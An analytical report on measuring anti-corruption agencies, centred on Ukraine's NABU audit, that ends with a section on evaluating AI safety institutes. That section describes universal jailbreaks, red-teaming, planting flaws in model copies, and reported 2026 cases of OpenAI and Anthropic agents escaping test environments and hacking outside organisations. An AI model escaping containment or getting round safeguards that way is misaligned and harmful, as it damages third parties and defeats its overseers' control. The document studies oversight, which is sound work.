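Most agencies can't dig up 600 roads, but many introduce programmes a few places at a time because they lack the staff to start everywhere at once. They can choose the order by lot at no extra cost. An anti-corruption agency that wants to check purchasing at 24 hospitals might take eight a year. In the first year, it can compare what the first eight pay for standard items such as gloves and saline with what the other 16 pay. The measure should come from outside the agency's case files, since cases will rise wherever it starts looking. Hospitals near the end of the queue may also improve their purchasing before their turn, which would make the programme look less effective than it is.

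Warning letters cost even less. In a Danish experiment published in 2011, the economist Henrik Kleven and colleagues sent randomly chosen taxpayers a letter warning of an audit. Those who got one reported more of the income that the tax authority couldn't check against employers' records, and a letter that promised a certain audit worked better than one that gave a 50% chance. The Brazilian experiment suggests a similar saving, since the agency warned 120 mayors and had to audit only 30. Agencies have to carry out the audits they promise, or later letters won't deter people.

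The main limit on trials of warning letters is the number of firms they need. Suppose 10% of firms break a rule and a letter reduces that to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the agency would need about 3,200 firms that got the letter and 3,200 that didn't. If the letter halved the rate to 5%, about 430 in each group would be enough. A small regulator can't inspect 6,400 firms, so these trials suit offences that show up in records it already holds, such as late or missing returns. If news of the letter is likely to spread, the regulator should choose towns or trades at random instead of single firms, as Olken did with subdistricts, which takes even more firms.

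An agency that can't run any experiment can still calculate how much deterrence it would need to cover its costs. This is a break-even calculation:

offences to deter = (cost of the programme − its other benefits) ÷ harm from one offence

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a team checking public contracts costs £600,000 a year, recovers nothing, and deals with frauds that do £50,000 of harm on average. It has to deter 12 frauds a year to cover its cost. If random audits suggest that there would otherwise be 300 a year, that is 4% of them, which looks modest beside the 8% in Brazil and the 30% in Java. If there would be only 40, the team has to deter 30%, as Olken's auditors did when every village knew they were coming.

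Olken's figures can be used to estimate how much theft the audits had to prevent to pay for themselves. An audit cost $335 a village, or $366 including the villagers' time, and theft fell by $468 a village. The audits would therefore have paid for themselves with about three-quarters of the fall he measured, or six to seven percentage points instead of 8.5. A fall of 4.8 points, his lowest estimate, would not have been enough. This calculation treats stolen money as a complete loss, although the officials who steal it can spend it. In a fuller calculation, Olken counted the stolen money as a benefit to the officials and added the value of longer-lasting roads, and the audits still had a net benefit of about $245 a village.

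The result can be no more reliable than the figure used for harm. The Serious Fraud Office spent about £90 million in 2025-26, so if deterrence were its only benefit, it would have to prevent £90 million of harm a year to cover that cost. That is nine pension frauds of £10 million each, or 4,500 invoice frauds of £20,000 each. A director who picks the harm figure after seeing the cost can make almost any budget look worthwhile, so somebody outside the agency should set it beforehand, preferably from what victims lost in past cases.

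## Evaluating an anti-corruption agency as a whole

Case counts, random audits and estimates of deterrence each cover one part of an agency's work. An anti-corruption agency may also train officials, advise ministries on safer purchasing rules and discipline its own staff, and it gets its money and powers from politicians it may one day investigate. Governments and donors therefore sometimes pay for an evaluation of the whole agency. Mathisen, Johnsøn and colleagues (2011) looked for such evaluations for *How to monitor and evaluate anti-corruption agencies*, a set of guidelines from the Norwegian research centre U4, and found surprisingly few. Even fewer measured outcomes, so it was unclear whether agencies with a bad reputation were performing poorly or had just been poorly measured.

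### The order of work

The U4 guidelines and Schütte's 2017 brief, which draws on them, start from the agency's purpose and come to the figures later.

1. Read the mandate. An agency that can only advise ministries shouldn't have to answer for convictions.
2. Write down how each activity is supposed to reduce corruption, one link at a time. Evaluators call this a theory of change.
3. Choose several indicators for each link, from different sources.
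4. Measure the starting point, or baseline, before the activity begins.
5. Decide which of the results the agency can fairly answer for.

Schütte describes the case of an agency whose investigators start sharing what they learn with its prevention staff. The output is the number of files that pass between the two teams. The first outcome is that an office the agency once investigated adopts safer procedures. The final outcome, which evaluators usually call the impact, is that fewer of the office's customers report corruption. The agency controls how many files its teams share, has some influence over the office's procedures and has much less influence over bribery there.

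Suppose the share of applicants who paid a bribe at a building permit office falls from 20% to 12%. To attribute the fall to the agency, an evaluator needs to compare the office with similar ones that the agency left alone. Where there are none, Schütte recommends contribution analysis, which tests only whether the agency was one of the causes. The evaluator checks that the steps linking the agency's work to the fall happened in the right order and looks for other explanations. If bribes fell only at the counters that used the agency's new procedures, the agency probably contributed. If they started falling two months before the procedures were introduced, when the office got a new director, it probably contributed less. The method cannot show what percentage of the fall was due to the agency, and it depends on the evaluator thinking of the right alternative explanations.

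### Two checklists

Outsiders can also grade an agency against a fixed list of indicators. Transparency International's *Anti-Corruption Agencies (ACAs) Strengthening Initiative* (2018) has 50, in six groups covering independence, resources, accountability, enforcement, prevention and cooperation. Researchers score each indicator low, medium or high. The tool separates the agency's own performance from "enabling factors" such as its budget and legal powers, which helps a reader tell whether a weak agency used its resources and powers badly or lacked them.

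The campaign group's national branch normally carries out the assessment, which takes about six months. It first tries to get the agency's cooperation. The manual tells researchers to "be positive" and to avoid naming and shaming, which probably gets them more interviews and documents but may also make their scores gentler. The agency may pay part of the cost, but not all.

The second checklist comes from a meeting in Jakarta in 2012, where about 50 experts, including current and former heads of agencies, agreed on 16 principles for what an agency needs to be independent. U4's *Assessing compliance with the Jakarta Principles* turns the principles into 50 questions, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. One question is how a government can remove the agency's head. The agency scores 1 if the law requires at least two branches of the state to take part, 0.5 if it requires only one, and 0 if there is no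 legal procedure.

Each principle counts equally towards the total of 50, so each is worth 3.125 points however many questions it has. Permanence has one question, on whether a decree, a law or the constitution established the agency, while adequate resources has six. Moving an agency from ordinary law into the constitution therefore adds about 1.6 points, the same as improving all six answers about resources by half a mark. Few agency heads would consider these changes equally valuable. U4 puts more weight on the answers to individual questions than on the total, which avoids much of this problem.

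The questions about funding are also rough. One uses a threshold of one US dollar per inhabitant and another uses 0.2% of the national budget, and the same thresholds apply to an agency that prosecutes ministers and one that only runs training courses. When U4 tried the framework on three agencies, it could answer only about half of the questions from public sources.

A more basic limit is that the Jakarta grading measures the conditions an agency works under, so an agency could score 50 out of 50 without ever opening a case. According to U4, nobody has systematically tested whether agencies that comply with the principles perform better.

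| Instrument | What it measures | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency International's tool | Performance and working conditions | Documents and interviews | Depends on the agency's goodwill |
| Jakarta grading | Legal and practical independence | Laws, budgets and interviews | Includes no results |
| Full external audit | How the agency worked over a set period | Case files, internal records, interviews and surveys | Expensive, and needs legal access |

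### The audit of Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau

Ukraine established the National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) in 2015 to investigate corruption among senior officials. A separate, specialised prosecutor's office takes its cases to the High Anti-Corruption Court. The law requires an external audit of the bureau every year, but nobody completed one until 2025. In an earlier, unsuccessful attempt in 2017, the government, parliament and president each picked one auditor. In *Appointment of former top official as NABU auditor undermines credibility*, Transparency International Ukraine questioned whether the three could be objective. Their selection mattered because a negative audit was then the only way to dismiss the bureau's director.

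In September 2024 Ukraine's government appointed a commission of three foreign experts, Martin Arpo, Robert Westbrooks and Hermione Cronje, to audit the country's anti-corruption bureau, NABU. International organisations had proposed all three. Westbrooks wrote in *NABU's Audit* that there was no internationally accepted list of benchmarks for such an agency, so the commission had to develop its own. It chose 38 criteria in five areas and gave extra weight to investigations and integrity. The commission compared the bureau's processes with international good practice and did not try to measure how much corruption there was in Ukraine.

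The auditors examined the period from March 2023, when the current director took office, to November 2024. They read files from closed cases, interviewed staff and prosecutors, and ran surveys. Their report came out in May 2025. The table combines the ratings that Transparency International Ukraine published with the scores in *10 years of impunity and the decline of the anti-corruption flagship*, a hostile article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

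| Area | Rating | Score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and investigating high-level corruption | Substantially effective | 2 |
| Integrity, accountability and transparency | Moderately effective | 1 |
| Leadership, strategy and resources | Moderately effective | 1 |
| Cooperation with other Ukrainian agencies | Moderately effective | 1 |
| International cooperation | Substantially effective | 2 |
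| Overall | Moderately effective | 1.4 |

The weights make little difference here. The plain average of the five scores is 1.4, and counting the two weightier areas double would make it 1.43. The top rating, "highly effective", covers 2.5 to 3, the scores that round to 3. If the commission set the lower ratings by rounding too, "substantially effective" starts at 1.5, and scoring 2 instead of 1 in one more area would have raised the plain average to 1.6. The overall rating that most newspapers reported therefore probably depended on the score in a single area.

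The criteria behind the scores are more informative. Transparency International Ukraine reports that the auditors found more guilty verdicts and fewer acquittals than before. The auditors credited the bureau and the prosecutors with correcting earlier mistakes, but noted that part of the rise in guilty verdicts came from more frequent plea agreements. The courts sent back no indictments during the period. Detectives, prosecutors and judges all contribute to a verdict, which may be why the commission recommended similar audits of the prosecutor's office and the court.

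The auditors could not fully assess the bureau's asset recovery. Its records omitted the value of seized property and the legal grounds for seizing it, and it had no register of the financial investigations that should run alongside criminal ones. Ukrainian courts mostly confiscate property as a punishment, which foreign courts will not enforce. The alternative, special confiscation, requires evidence that links the property to the crime. Ukraine had sent only one special confiscation verdict from the bureau's cases to another country for enforcement. The auditors recommended training detectives to collect the necessary evidence, which they can do long before any money is recovered.

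The auditors were uneasy about the bureau's figures in general, because staff still collected most of them by hand. According to UNN, the report says the commission could not independently verify the bureau's statistics. Court verdicts are easier to recount than seized assets, so the findings on convictions are probably more reliable than those on seized assets.

Much of the rest of the audit concerned management. The bureau's strategy, which had no measurable indicators, had expired in 2023. Staff had fully carried out 148 of the 233 activities in its action plan, but many of these were too vague for anyone to know what they had achieved. Three-quarters of the 90 recommendations from a 2023 technical assessment were still outstanding. Managers had closed another, on testing staff integrity, based on an internal memo that the auditors found inaccurate. Several detectives complained that managers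 had reproached them for reporting misconduct.

The commission made 26 recommendations to the bureau, including a strategic plan with measurable indicators, better protection for whistleblowers and independent checks on published data. It also raised seven matters for parliament and other bodies. The most sensitive was wiretapping, for which the bureau depended on the Security Service of Ukraine, an agency whose officers it might need to investigate.

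### One score, several verdicts

NABU's announcement, *External independent evaluation completed*, was subtitled "NABU's effectiveness confirmed". It listed several weaknesses but left out the overall rating. A later NABU report gave the rating, "substantially effective", and described it as one of the highest possible, though it is the second of four levels.

EUACI, a European Union programme that had supported the audit commission's work, noted in *The first ever External Assessment of NABU is presented* that the bureau had achieved its objectives "to some extent". Transparency International Ukraine treated the audit report mainly as a list of recommended fixes, many of which it had already proposed. It also objected that the bureau relied too much on quantity when appraising detectives, a problem the score doesn't capture. The auditors had themselves asked whether the appraisal system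 rewarded long and complex investigations enough.

UNN wrongly argued that no part of the bureau was effective because none had scored 3, when a score of 2 means substantially effective. It also claimed, without evidence, that the auditors had kept the score slightly above zero to protect the director, but 1.4 is not close to zero. The suspicion did relate to a real rule. Transparency International Ukraine explains that if either of two key indicators had scored zero through the director's own failure or abuse of power, the bureau would have counted as ineffective and the director would have faced dismissal. Everyone with an interest in his job therefore had a reason to care more about the grade than about the recommendations.

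UNN's better points were about specific figures. It quotes the report as saying that the number of suspects in defence cases fell from 25 in 2023 to seven in 2024, during the war and although defence was a priority sector. It also reports that only 7% of suspects were high-ranking officials. That share looks low for a bureau with this mandate, although one case against a minister can involve a dozen accomplices. The European Commission later advised the bureau to focus more on cases with significant impact, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *Limited progress in the fight against corruption*.

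Ukrainian News' *An international audit has found some serious issues at the NABU* quotes a commentator, Oleg Postenak, who wanted to dissolve the bureau. He compared the 1.9 billion hryvnias it cost in 2024 with the 823 million it returned. The bureau preferred to cite a total of 10 billion hryvnias reimbursed to the state. Both sides relied on asset-recovery figures, which had worried the auditors most. Comparing the bureau's cost with the money it returned also ignores deterrence.

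Acquittals produced a similar dispute. The bureau said the auditors had noted a consistently low rate. UNN's *One in eight NABU and SAPO cases resulted in acquittal in court* reports a rate of 12.5%, taken from an earlier study by civil society groups, and attributes the acquittals to poor evidence. One acquittal in eight cases isn't obviously too many for a body that should be taking difficult cases against well-defended people.

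Ukraine's corruption prevention agency, the NACP, had a similar experience in 2023. Its auditors wrote that its performance "generally did not reach the threshold of ineffectiveness", according to Transparency International Ukraine's *A heavy workload for the NACP*. The NACP (2023) announced that it had met most of the performance criteria.

### What followed for the bureau's independence

In June 2025, a month after the report, the bureau named a serving deputy prime minister, Oleksiy Chernyshov, as a suspect in a land case. He denied wrongdoing. On 22 July parliament passed a law that let the Prosecutor General, a political appointee, reassign the bureau's cases to other agencies. After protests, parliament passed another law on 31 July that restored most of the bureau's independence. Demchuk, a legal adviser at Transparency International Ukraine, calls the second law a compromise because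 it also gave the Security Service more oversight of the bureau. The auditors had recommended making the bureau less dependent on that service.

Nothing suggests that the audit caused the July law. Demchuk complains that members of parliament who wanted to improve the system had a ready list of reforms and ignored it. The bureau's director also described public searches of his staff and a campaign to discredit them. According to NV's *EU flags concerns over state pressure on NABU* (2025), by November the European Commission was warning that some politicians and law enforcement officials were trying to undermine the anti-corruption bodies, and it expressed concern about a new parliamentary commission of inquiry.

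Bodnar's *The Temporary Investigation Commission has cast doubt on NABU's internal controls* reports that that commission later criticised the bureau's internal controls because none of its staff had faced corruption charges between 2022 and 2025. The absence of charges could reflect honest staff or lax supervision. The auditors' finding that managers discouraged complaints is better evidence of lax supervision, and it would be a mistake to dismiss the criticism only because the bureau's opponents made it.

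The crisis barely showed in the bureau's output. NABU reported 218 new suspects in 2025, compared with about 260 in 2023, based on percentages UNN quotes from the audit.

### Why agencies that work get attacked

An agency that prosecutes ministers, and not only minor officials, threatens people who can cut its budget, change the law that governs it or replace its head. Gabriel Kuris, who studied agencies in several countries for Princeton University, found in *From Underdogs to Watchdogs* (2014) that agencies were better able to withstand such retaliation when they had allies among the public, the press, other state bodies and foreign governments, and when their own conduct gave opponents little to use against them.

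Whether an anti-corruption agency survives can be a misleading measure of its performance, and Guatemala is a clear example. A commission with United Nations backing began work there in 2007 alongside local prosecutors. In 2015 their evidence of a customs fraud led to the resignations of the vice-president and then the president, Otto Pérez Molina. Two years later, prosecutors and the commission sought to investigate the next president, Jimmy Morales, over campaign money. He tried to expel the commission's head, but the Constitutional Court stopped him. In 2018 he refused to renew the commission's mandate, and it closed in September 2019.

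Nepal's anti-corruption commission shows that hostility can take a quieter form and is sometimes deserved. The commission prosecuted former ministers and senior officials in the early 2000s. After its chief's term ended in 2006, successive governments left the post empty for more than six years. Lokman Singh Karki, appointed chief in 2013, was accused of using the commission to intimidate critics. Members of parliament moved to impeach him in 2016, and early the next year the Supreme Court ruled that he had not been qualified for the job.

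Political attacks alone are therefore weak evidence of effectiveness. It helps to check whether the attack followed a particular case, whether the critics proposed a remedy for the fault they complained about, and whether that remedy would also have protected a suspect. Guatemala fits the pattern of retaliation on all three counts, while a court's removal of Karki does not.

Public support can also harm an agency's work. After the 2025 protests in Kyiv, Kovalenko argued in *People with carton cards defended the independence of SAPO and NABU* that unconditional backing from civil society had led the anti-corruption bodies to pay less attention to legality, ethics and the quality of their investigations.

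### Why perception indices make poor grades

When an agency has no agreed measure of success, politicians and journalists often judge it by its country's place in an international ranking. The best known is Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, which combines surveys of business people and expert assessments into a score from 0 (very corrupt) to 100 (very clean).

A national score is too broad to grade one agency. Suppose an agency supervises hospital purchasing, which accounts for 3% of a country's bribes, and halves them. The national total falls by 1.5%, which no expert would notice. The index is also slow, because some of its sources are more than a year old when it is published. Small changes are within its margin of error. Ukraine's score fell from 36 in 2023 to 35 in 2024, while the auditors were recording more convictions and fewer acquittals.

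The score can also fall when an agency is effective. Schütte points out that people's opinions may reflect increased press coverage of an agency's investigations, even when corruption itself hasn't increased. Guatemala's score fell from 32 in 2014 to 28 in 2015, the year the commission helped to bring down a president. Transparency International's own assessment tool uses a country's perceived level of corruption as background and leaves it out of the scoring.

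Surveys that ask about experience are more useful, especially in the sector where the agency works. The United Nations' indicator for its target on bribery is the share of people who paid a bribe to an official, or were asked for one, in the past year. It doesn't measure the size of the bribes or other kinds of corruption. Hong Kong's anti-corruption commission pays independent firms to survey the public every year about corruption and the commission's work, and to ask people the reasons for their answers. The reasons can help to show whether a bad result comes from the agency or from recent news coverage.

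### A one-page scorecard

The following scorecard is for an invented agency with 40 staff that investigates and tries to prevent bribery in public purchasing.

| Measure | Definition | Main distortion | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports answered | Share of corruption reports that get a written decision, with reasons, within 30 days | Staff reject awkward reports to meet the deadline | Target: 90% |
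| Random audits | Number of contracts that staff pick by lot and audit in full | Shallow audits | Target: 100 a year |
| Complaints about staff | Share that an outside adjudicator decides within 90 days | Managers discourage complaints | Target: 90% |
| Signs of corruption | Share of randomly audited contracts with at least one warning sign from a fixed list | Officials learn to avoid the signs on the list | Watch |
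| Results for people charged | Each year's defendants, by whether they were convicted at trial, pleaded guilty, were acquitted, had charges dropped or are waiting | The agency picks easy cases | Watch |
| Declined cases | Share of 20 randomly chosen files that outside lawyers would have pursued | Staff write files to justify the refusal | Watch |
| Money returned | Money that victims have received, by year of the court order | The agency prefers defendants who can pay | Watch |
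| Bidders asked for bribes | Share of firms bidding for public contracts that report a request in a confidential survey | Fear, or repeating rumours | Watch |

The three measures with targets are outputs that the agency controls, and pursuing those targets does limited damage if somebody rechecks a sample of the work. The other five depend on courts, defendants and other officials, or would become unreliable if the agency had to meet targets for them. A target for fewer signs of corruption, for example, would reward auditors for not finding any.

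The agency might meet all three targets without reducing bribery at all. To prevent that, the director should have to give a parliamentary committee a written explanation of any large change in the other five figures. Disagreement between measures can help the committee decide what to check. If the audits find more warning signs while fewer bidders report requests for bribes, the auditors may have improved, or firms may have become more afraid to answer. The committee can then ask for a second team to repeat some of the audits.

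The agency should judge changes by three-year averages because 100 audits is a small sample. It should report its handful of defendants as numbers rather than percentages.

The scorecard has no total because adding the eight measures together would require weights that nobody could justify, and most readers would look only at the total, as many did with the 1.4 in Ukraine. A parliament needs some way to remove a bad director, but it can set out the grounds in a separate law, with a hearing and a decision by more than one branch of the state. Staff could then admit a poor result on the scorecard without putting the director's job at risk.

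An outside body should run the survey and choose the files for review. The random audits use the most resources. At 60 hours each, 100 audits take 6,000 hours a year, or about four full-time employees, a tenth of the agency's staff. Halving the number of audits would free two people for investigations but make the estimate of corruption about 40% less precise.

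## Measuring AI safety institutes that test but do not punish

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, and research their risks. They bring no charges, so they cannot report the outcomes of cases as an anti-corruption agency can. Like other agencies, they have to show what they do with their money, and they mostly do so by counting the tests they run, the tools they build and the flaws they find.

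### What the institutes can and cannot do

The British government opened the first of these institutes in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, how well it works without human help, and how easily users can get round its safeguards. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, describes three methods. Automated tests put hundreds of questions to a model to gauge its abilities quickly. In red-teaming, experts on a threat try to get dangerous help from the model. In human uplift studies, which resemble medical trials, people such as novices attempt a potentially harmful task with AI, and researchers measure how much it helps them.

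*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot make a company hand over a model. It also cannot block a release or fine anyone. In 2024 the government planned to give it a basis in law, but in 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* still listed the lack of legal powers over access among the gaps in British safeguards. The MPs want a separate regulator that could pause risky training and prohibit releases, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The institute would give that regulator and ministers technical evidence.

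The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 but left its main work largely unchanged, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. It too relies on voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

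### What they report about themselves

Most of the British figures come from the institute's own yearly reviews and blog. Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, listed ten achievements in *Our 2025 year in review*.

| Figure | Reported value | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested (UK) | 16 in the first year, more than 30 by December 2025 | How thorough each test was |
| Evaluations completed (US) | More than 40 by May 2026 | How many different models they covered |
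| Flaws found with OpenAI and Anthropic (UK) | "Dozens" | How serious they were, and how many the companies fixed |
| Flaws found in an exercise on AI agents (UK) | 62,000 | How many were different flaws |
| Software tools expanded or released (UK) | Four, including the testing platform Inspect | Whether other people's tests improved |
| Research grants (UK) | 60 projects, £27 million | How much of the money came from partners |

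The two institutes count different things. If staff test an early version of a model, test the finished version, and look at it again after release, the British total might rise by one and the American total by three.

Beaumont wrote that the institute had tested more systems than ever before. It had tested 16 models by November 2024 and "more than 30" by December 2025. If the total was 31, it tested 15 models in those 13 months, one fewer than in its first year. The total would have to be about 33 for his claim to be true, and the published figure is too imprecise to show whether it was.

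The flaws are even harder to add up. Beaumont's "dozens" came from tests of safeguards against biological misuse and included universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get a model to ignore its safety rules on almost any subject. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the parent department's 2025-26 accounts, report dozens of vulnerabilities that staff found in models before release. These may be the same flaws. The 62,000 came from an exercise with the security company Grey Swan on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. That number is probably so much larger because it counts successful attacks, and hundreds of attacks can exploit one weakness.

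Beaumont also said that the team had grown, but he gave no headcount. The £27 million in grants is for research on alignment, getting AI systems to do what people intend. The AI Security Institute announced that figure as the scheme's total after new partners had joined, so its own contribution was smaller.

### Comparing tests with cases

These figures have rough counterparts in the work of a fraud office or an inspectorate.

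| Institute's figure | Enforcement counterpart | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Cases opened | Investigators need a suspicion, but testers choose a model because it is new and powerful |
| Flaws found | Convictions | No judge, defence lawyer or appeal court checks a finding |
| Access that developers grant | Case selection | The company under test helps to decide whether the test happens |
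| Flaws fixed | Money returned to victims | The next version of the model can bring the flaw back |

The lack of a court to test an institute's findings matters less when testers find a flaw than when they find nothing. If they report a jailbreak, the developer can enter the same prompt and see whether it works. If they find nothing, the result is much harder to check. The model may be safe, or the testers may have missed a flaw, and the developer has no reason to dispute the result.

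A second institute could do part of a court's job. The British and American institutes had run several joint exercises by late 2024. If they tested the same model separately, they could estimate how many flaws both had missed, as a regulator can with a second team of inspectors. Suppose the British team finds 20 flaws and the American team 15, with 10 in common. The British team has found two-thirds of the flaws the American team found, which suggests that its 20 are about two-thirds of the total. That would make the total about 30, five more than the two teams found between them. As with the inspectors, the estimate is probably too low.

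Deterrence can reduce the number of flaws an institute finds, just as it can reduce the number of cases an enforcement agency brings. Developers who know that the institute will test a model have a reason to look for flaws first, which leaves fewer for the institute to find.

### Harm that did not happen

These institutes exist to prevent harm, so their success can't be measured by counting what happened. Suppose testers discover that a model will explain how to make a poison, and the developer fixes this before release. Nobody can know whether any customer would have asked for the instructions or used them. Olken could compare Indonesian villages that expected an audit with villages that did not, but developers release too few advanced models for a similar experiment, and deliberately leaving half of them untested would be hard to defend.

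The closest thing to an outcome that an institute can observe is whether a fix works. In an invented example, an institute reports 40 flaws to a developer, which replies that it has fixed 36. The testers repeat all 40 original attacks and find that 32 no longer work. When they change the wording slightly, only 24 stay blocked. The fix rate is 90% by the developer's account, 80% by the simple retest and 60% by the reworded one. The last figure matters most, since attackers will also change the wording. Testers can retest a public product without permission, but not a model that a company restricts to approved customers.

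An institute could also publish how long developers take to fix the flaws it reports. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said that a separate government service had cut the time taken to fix weaknesses in public bodies' computer systems from 50 days to eight, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The institute's figure should include flaws that are still open, because leaving them out would make a developer look faster for ignoring the difficult ones.

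Repeating one test on successive models can show whether safeguards are improving in general. Computer Weekly reported that the British testers found some way round the safeguards of every system they tried, but that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The institute can't claim all of that progress, because developers have their own safety teams and competitors to keep up with. The time also depends on the testers' skill, so if the institute's best people leave, jailbreaks will take longer to find and the safeguards will appear to have improved.

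Another possible measure is whether an institute's work changes decisions. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The next day he quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and said he wanted the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It is unclear whether the letter changed his mind, because the week before, a cyberattack that he said was assisted by AI had forced services at the work and pensions department offline. On the same Monday, Anthropic's chief executive said the company would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, but the timing doesn't show that the institute influenced that decision.

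A decision log would give better evidence. Before officials read a test report, they would write down what they planned to do, and afterwards they would record what they did. Ministers may dislike admitting that a report changed their plans, but officials could keep the log private and let an auditor publish the totals.

OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon told MPs that if the institute reported a dangerous model, his company would look into it immediately and could halt training or release. Lord Booth Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. Both added that they can't always switch off a model that another company hosts, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. These are promises about the future, so the useful figure would be how many times a developer has delayed, changed or withdrawn a model after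 a finding by the institute, and how many times it has declined to.

### Scoring warnings

Testers also make claims about where AI is heading, some of which can later be judged right or wrong. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, estimated that performance in some areas, including the length of cyber tasks that models could complete alone, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the institute's estimate for cyber tasks was under five months, and it thinks the strongest models since then have improved faster still, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Over a year, tasks become 2.8 times longer if they double every eight months and 5.3 times longer if they double every five. A department that planned for 2026 on the first estimate would have prepared for about half the growth implied by the second.

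The first estimate described a past trend and wasn't strictly a forecast. Most of the institute's other warnings are even harder to score.

| Statement | Date | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber task length is doubling every eight months | December 2025 | Yes, and it was soon too slow |
| AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it | November 2026 | No, because it has no date or probability |
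| There is no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems | November 2026 | Partly, since somebody could produce the evidence |
| There is no sign that the acceleration in cyber abilities will slow down | December 2026 | Yes, with tests in 2027 |

The letter to Burnham described the institute as "highly uncertain" about the second statement in the table. That is honest, but no outcome can disprove a warning that something "could" happen. Ilott and Leung quote a more testable warning from the UK's cyber security agency, that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. This gives a direction, a period and a rough probability. Testing it would still require a reliable count of attacks, and victims often can't tell whether the attacker used AI.

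Weather forecasters have a simple way to score probabilities, called the Brier score:

score = (stated probability − result)²

Each forecast's score is the square of the difference between the probability given and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. The institute could score its forecasts for tests such as Zero Energy, a simulated company network that staff spent five months building for models to attack. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Staff would have scored 0.81 if they had given that a 10% chance beforehand, and 0.09 if they had given it 70%. One forecast proves little, but comparing 30 or 40 with their results would show whether the institute tends to expect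 too much or too little.

Warnings about harm are harder to score than forecasts of what a model can do, because when a developer acts on a warning, the harm doesn't happen and the warning looks mistaken. An institute can reduce this problem by stating what it expects to happen if nobody changes anything, then scoring only the warnings that developers ignored. But the ignored warnings may be the less convincing ones, in which case the score would understate the institute's accuracy.

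### One failure in nine

Some people will want a simpler measure, the number of models an institute cleared that later caused trouble. The British institute would object to the word "cleared", since Ilott and Leung stress that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model's safety. In a hypothetical example, an institute tests 12 models, and a model has "passed" if its test report lists no serious flaw.

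| | Serious incident later | No serious incident so far |
|---|---|---|
| Passed (9) | 1 | 8 |
| Did not pass (3) | 0 | 3 |

The miss rate is one in nine, or 11%. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 44%, so the record is about equally consistent with an excellent tester and a poor one.

The 11% is the share of passed models that went wrong. Many readers will mistake it for the share of dangerous models that the tests missed. If all three models that did not pass were dangerous, the tests missed one dangerous model in four, or 25%. If all three were false alarms, the tests missed the only dangerous model. The table can't show how many of the three were dangerous, because the developers fixed them or kept them off the market.

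If the nine models have been in use for six months on average, the record covers four and a half model-years, and the eight without incidents may be too new to have had one. The incident may also be unrelated to what the institute tested. If a model passed a test on biological weapons and later leaked customers' data, the leak does not show that the test failed.

To show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%, an institute would need about 59 passed models with no incidents. The British institute took two years to test its first 30 or so. Reaching that level of confidence would take longer than that pace suggests, because developers build new models out of old ones, so the results aren't independent.

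Planting flaws would be quicker because the institute wouldn't have to wait for anybody to come to harm. A developer could make 20 copies of a model, train a known flaw into ten of them and give all 20 to testers who don't know which are which. If the testers identify eight of the ten flawed copies and wrongly flag one of the others, they have missed 20% of the flawed copies and raised false alarms on 10% of the rest. Ten flawed copies are too few for a precise figure, but the institute could repeat the exercise every few months. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the result is best read as an upper limit on the testers' skill.

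### What the incidents of 2026 show about the testers

Some people have taken several serious incidents in 2026 as proof that testing failed. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website. Anthropic also admitted that its agents had escaped from test environments and breached other organisations. The chair of the Commons science committee asked ministers how confident they were that developers' tests before release were robust enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

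Deciding whether any of these was a tester's failure requires knowing whether the institute had tested this version of the model, whether it had tested for this kind of behaviour, what it reported and when, and what the developer did in response. It was a tester's failure only if the institute had the model, looked for the behaviour and reported that it wasn't there.

The two OpenAI incidents happened while the company was testing or training its models, so an examination shortly before release would have come too late to prevent them. The failures were mainly in how OpenAI contained its agents, which is the developer's job and which the institute has no power to inspect. The incidents are therefore good evidence that testing before release leaves a large gap, and the Commons committee lists controls on training and internal use among the gaps. The incidents are weak evidence about whether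 the institute's tests are accurate.

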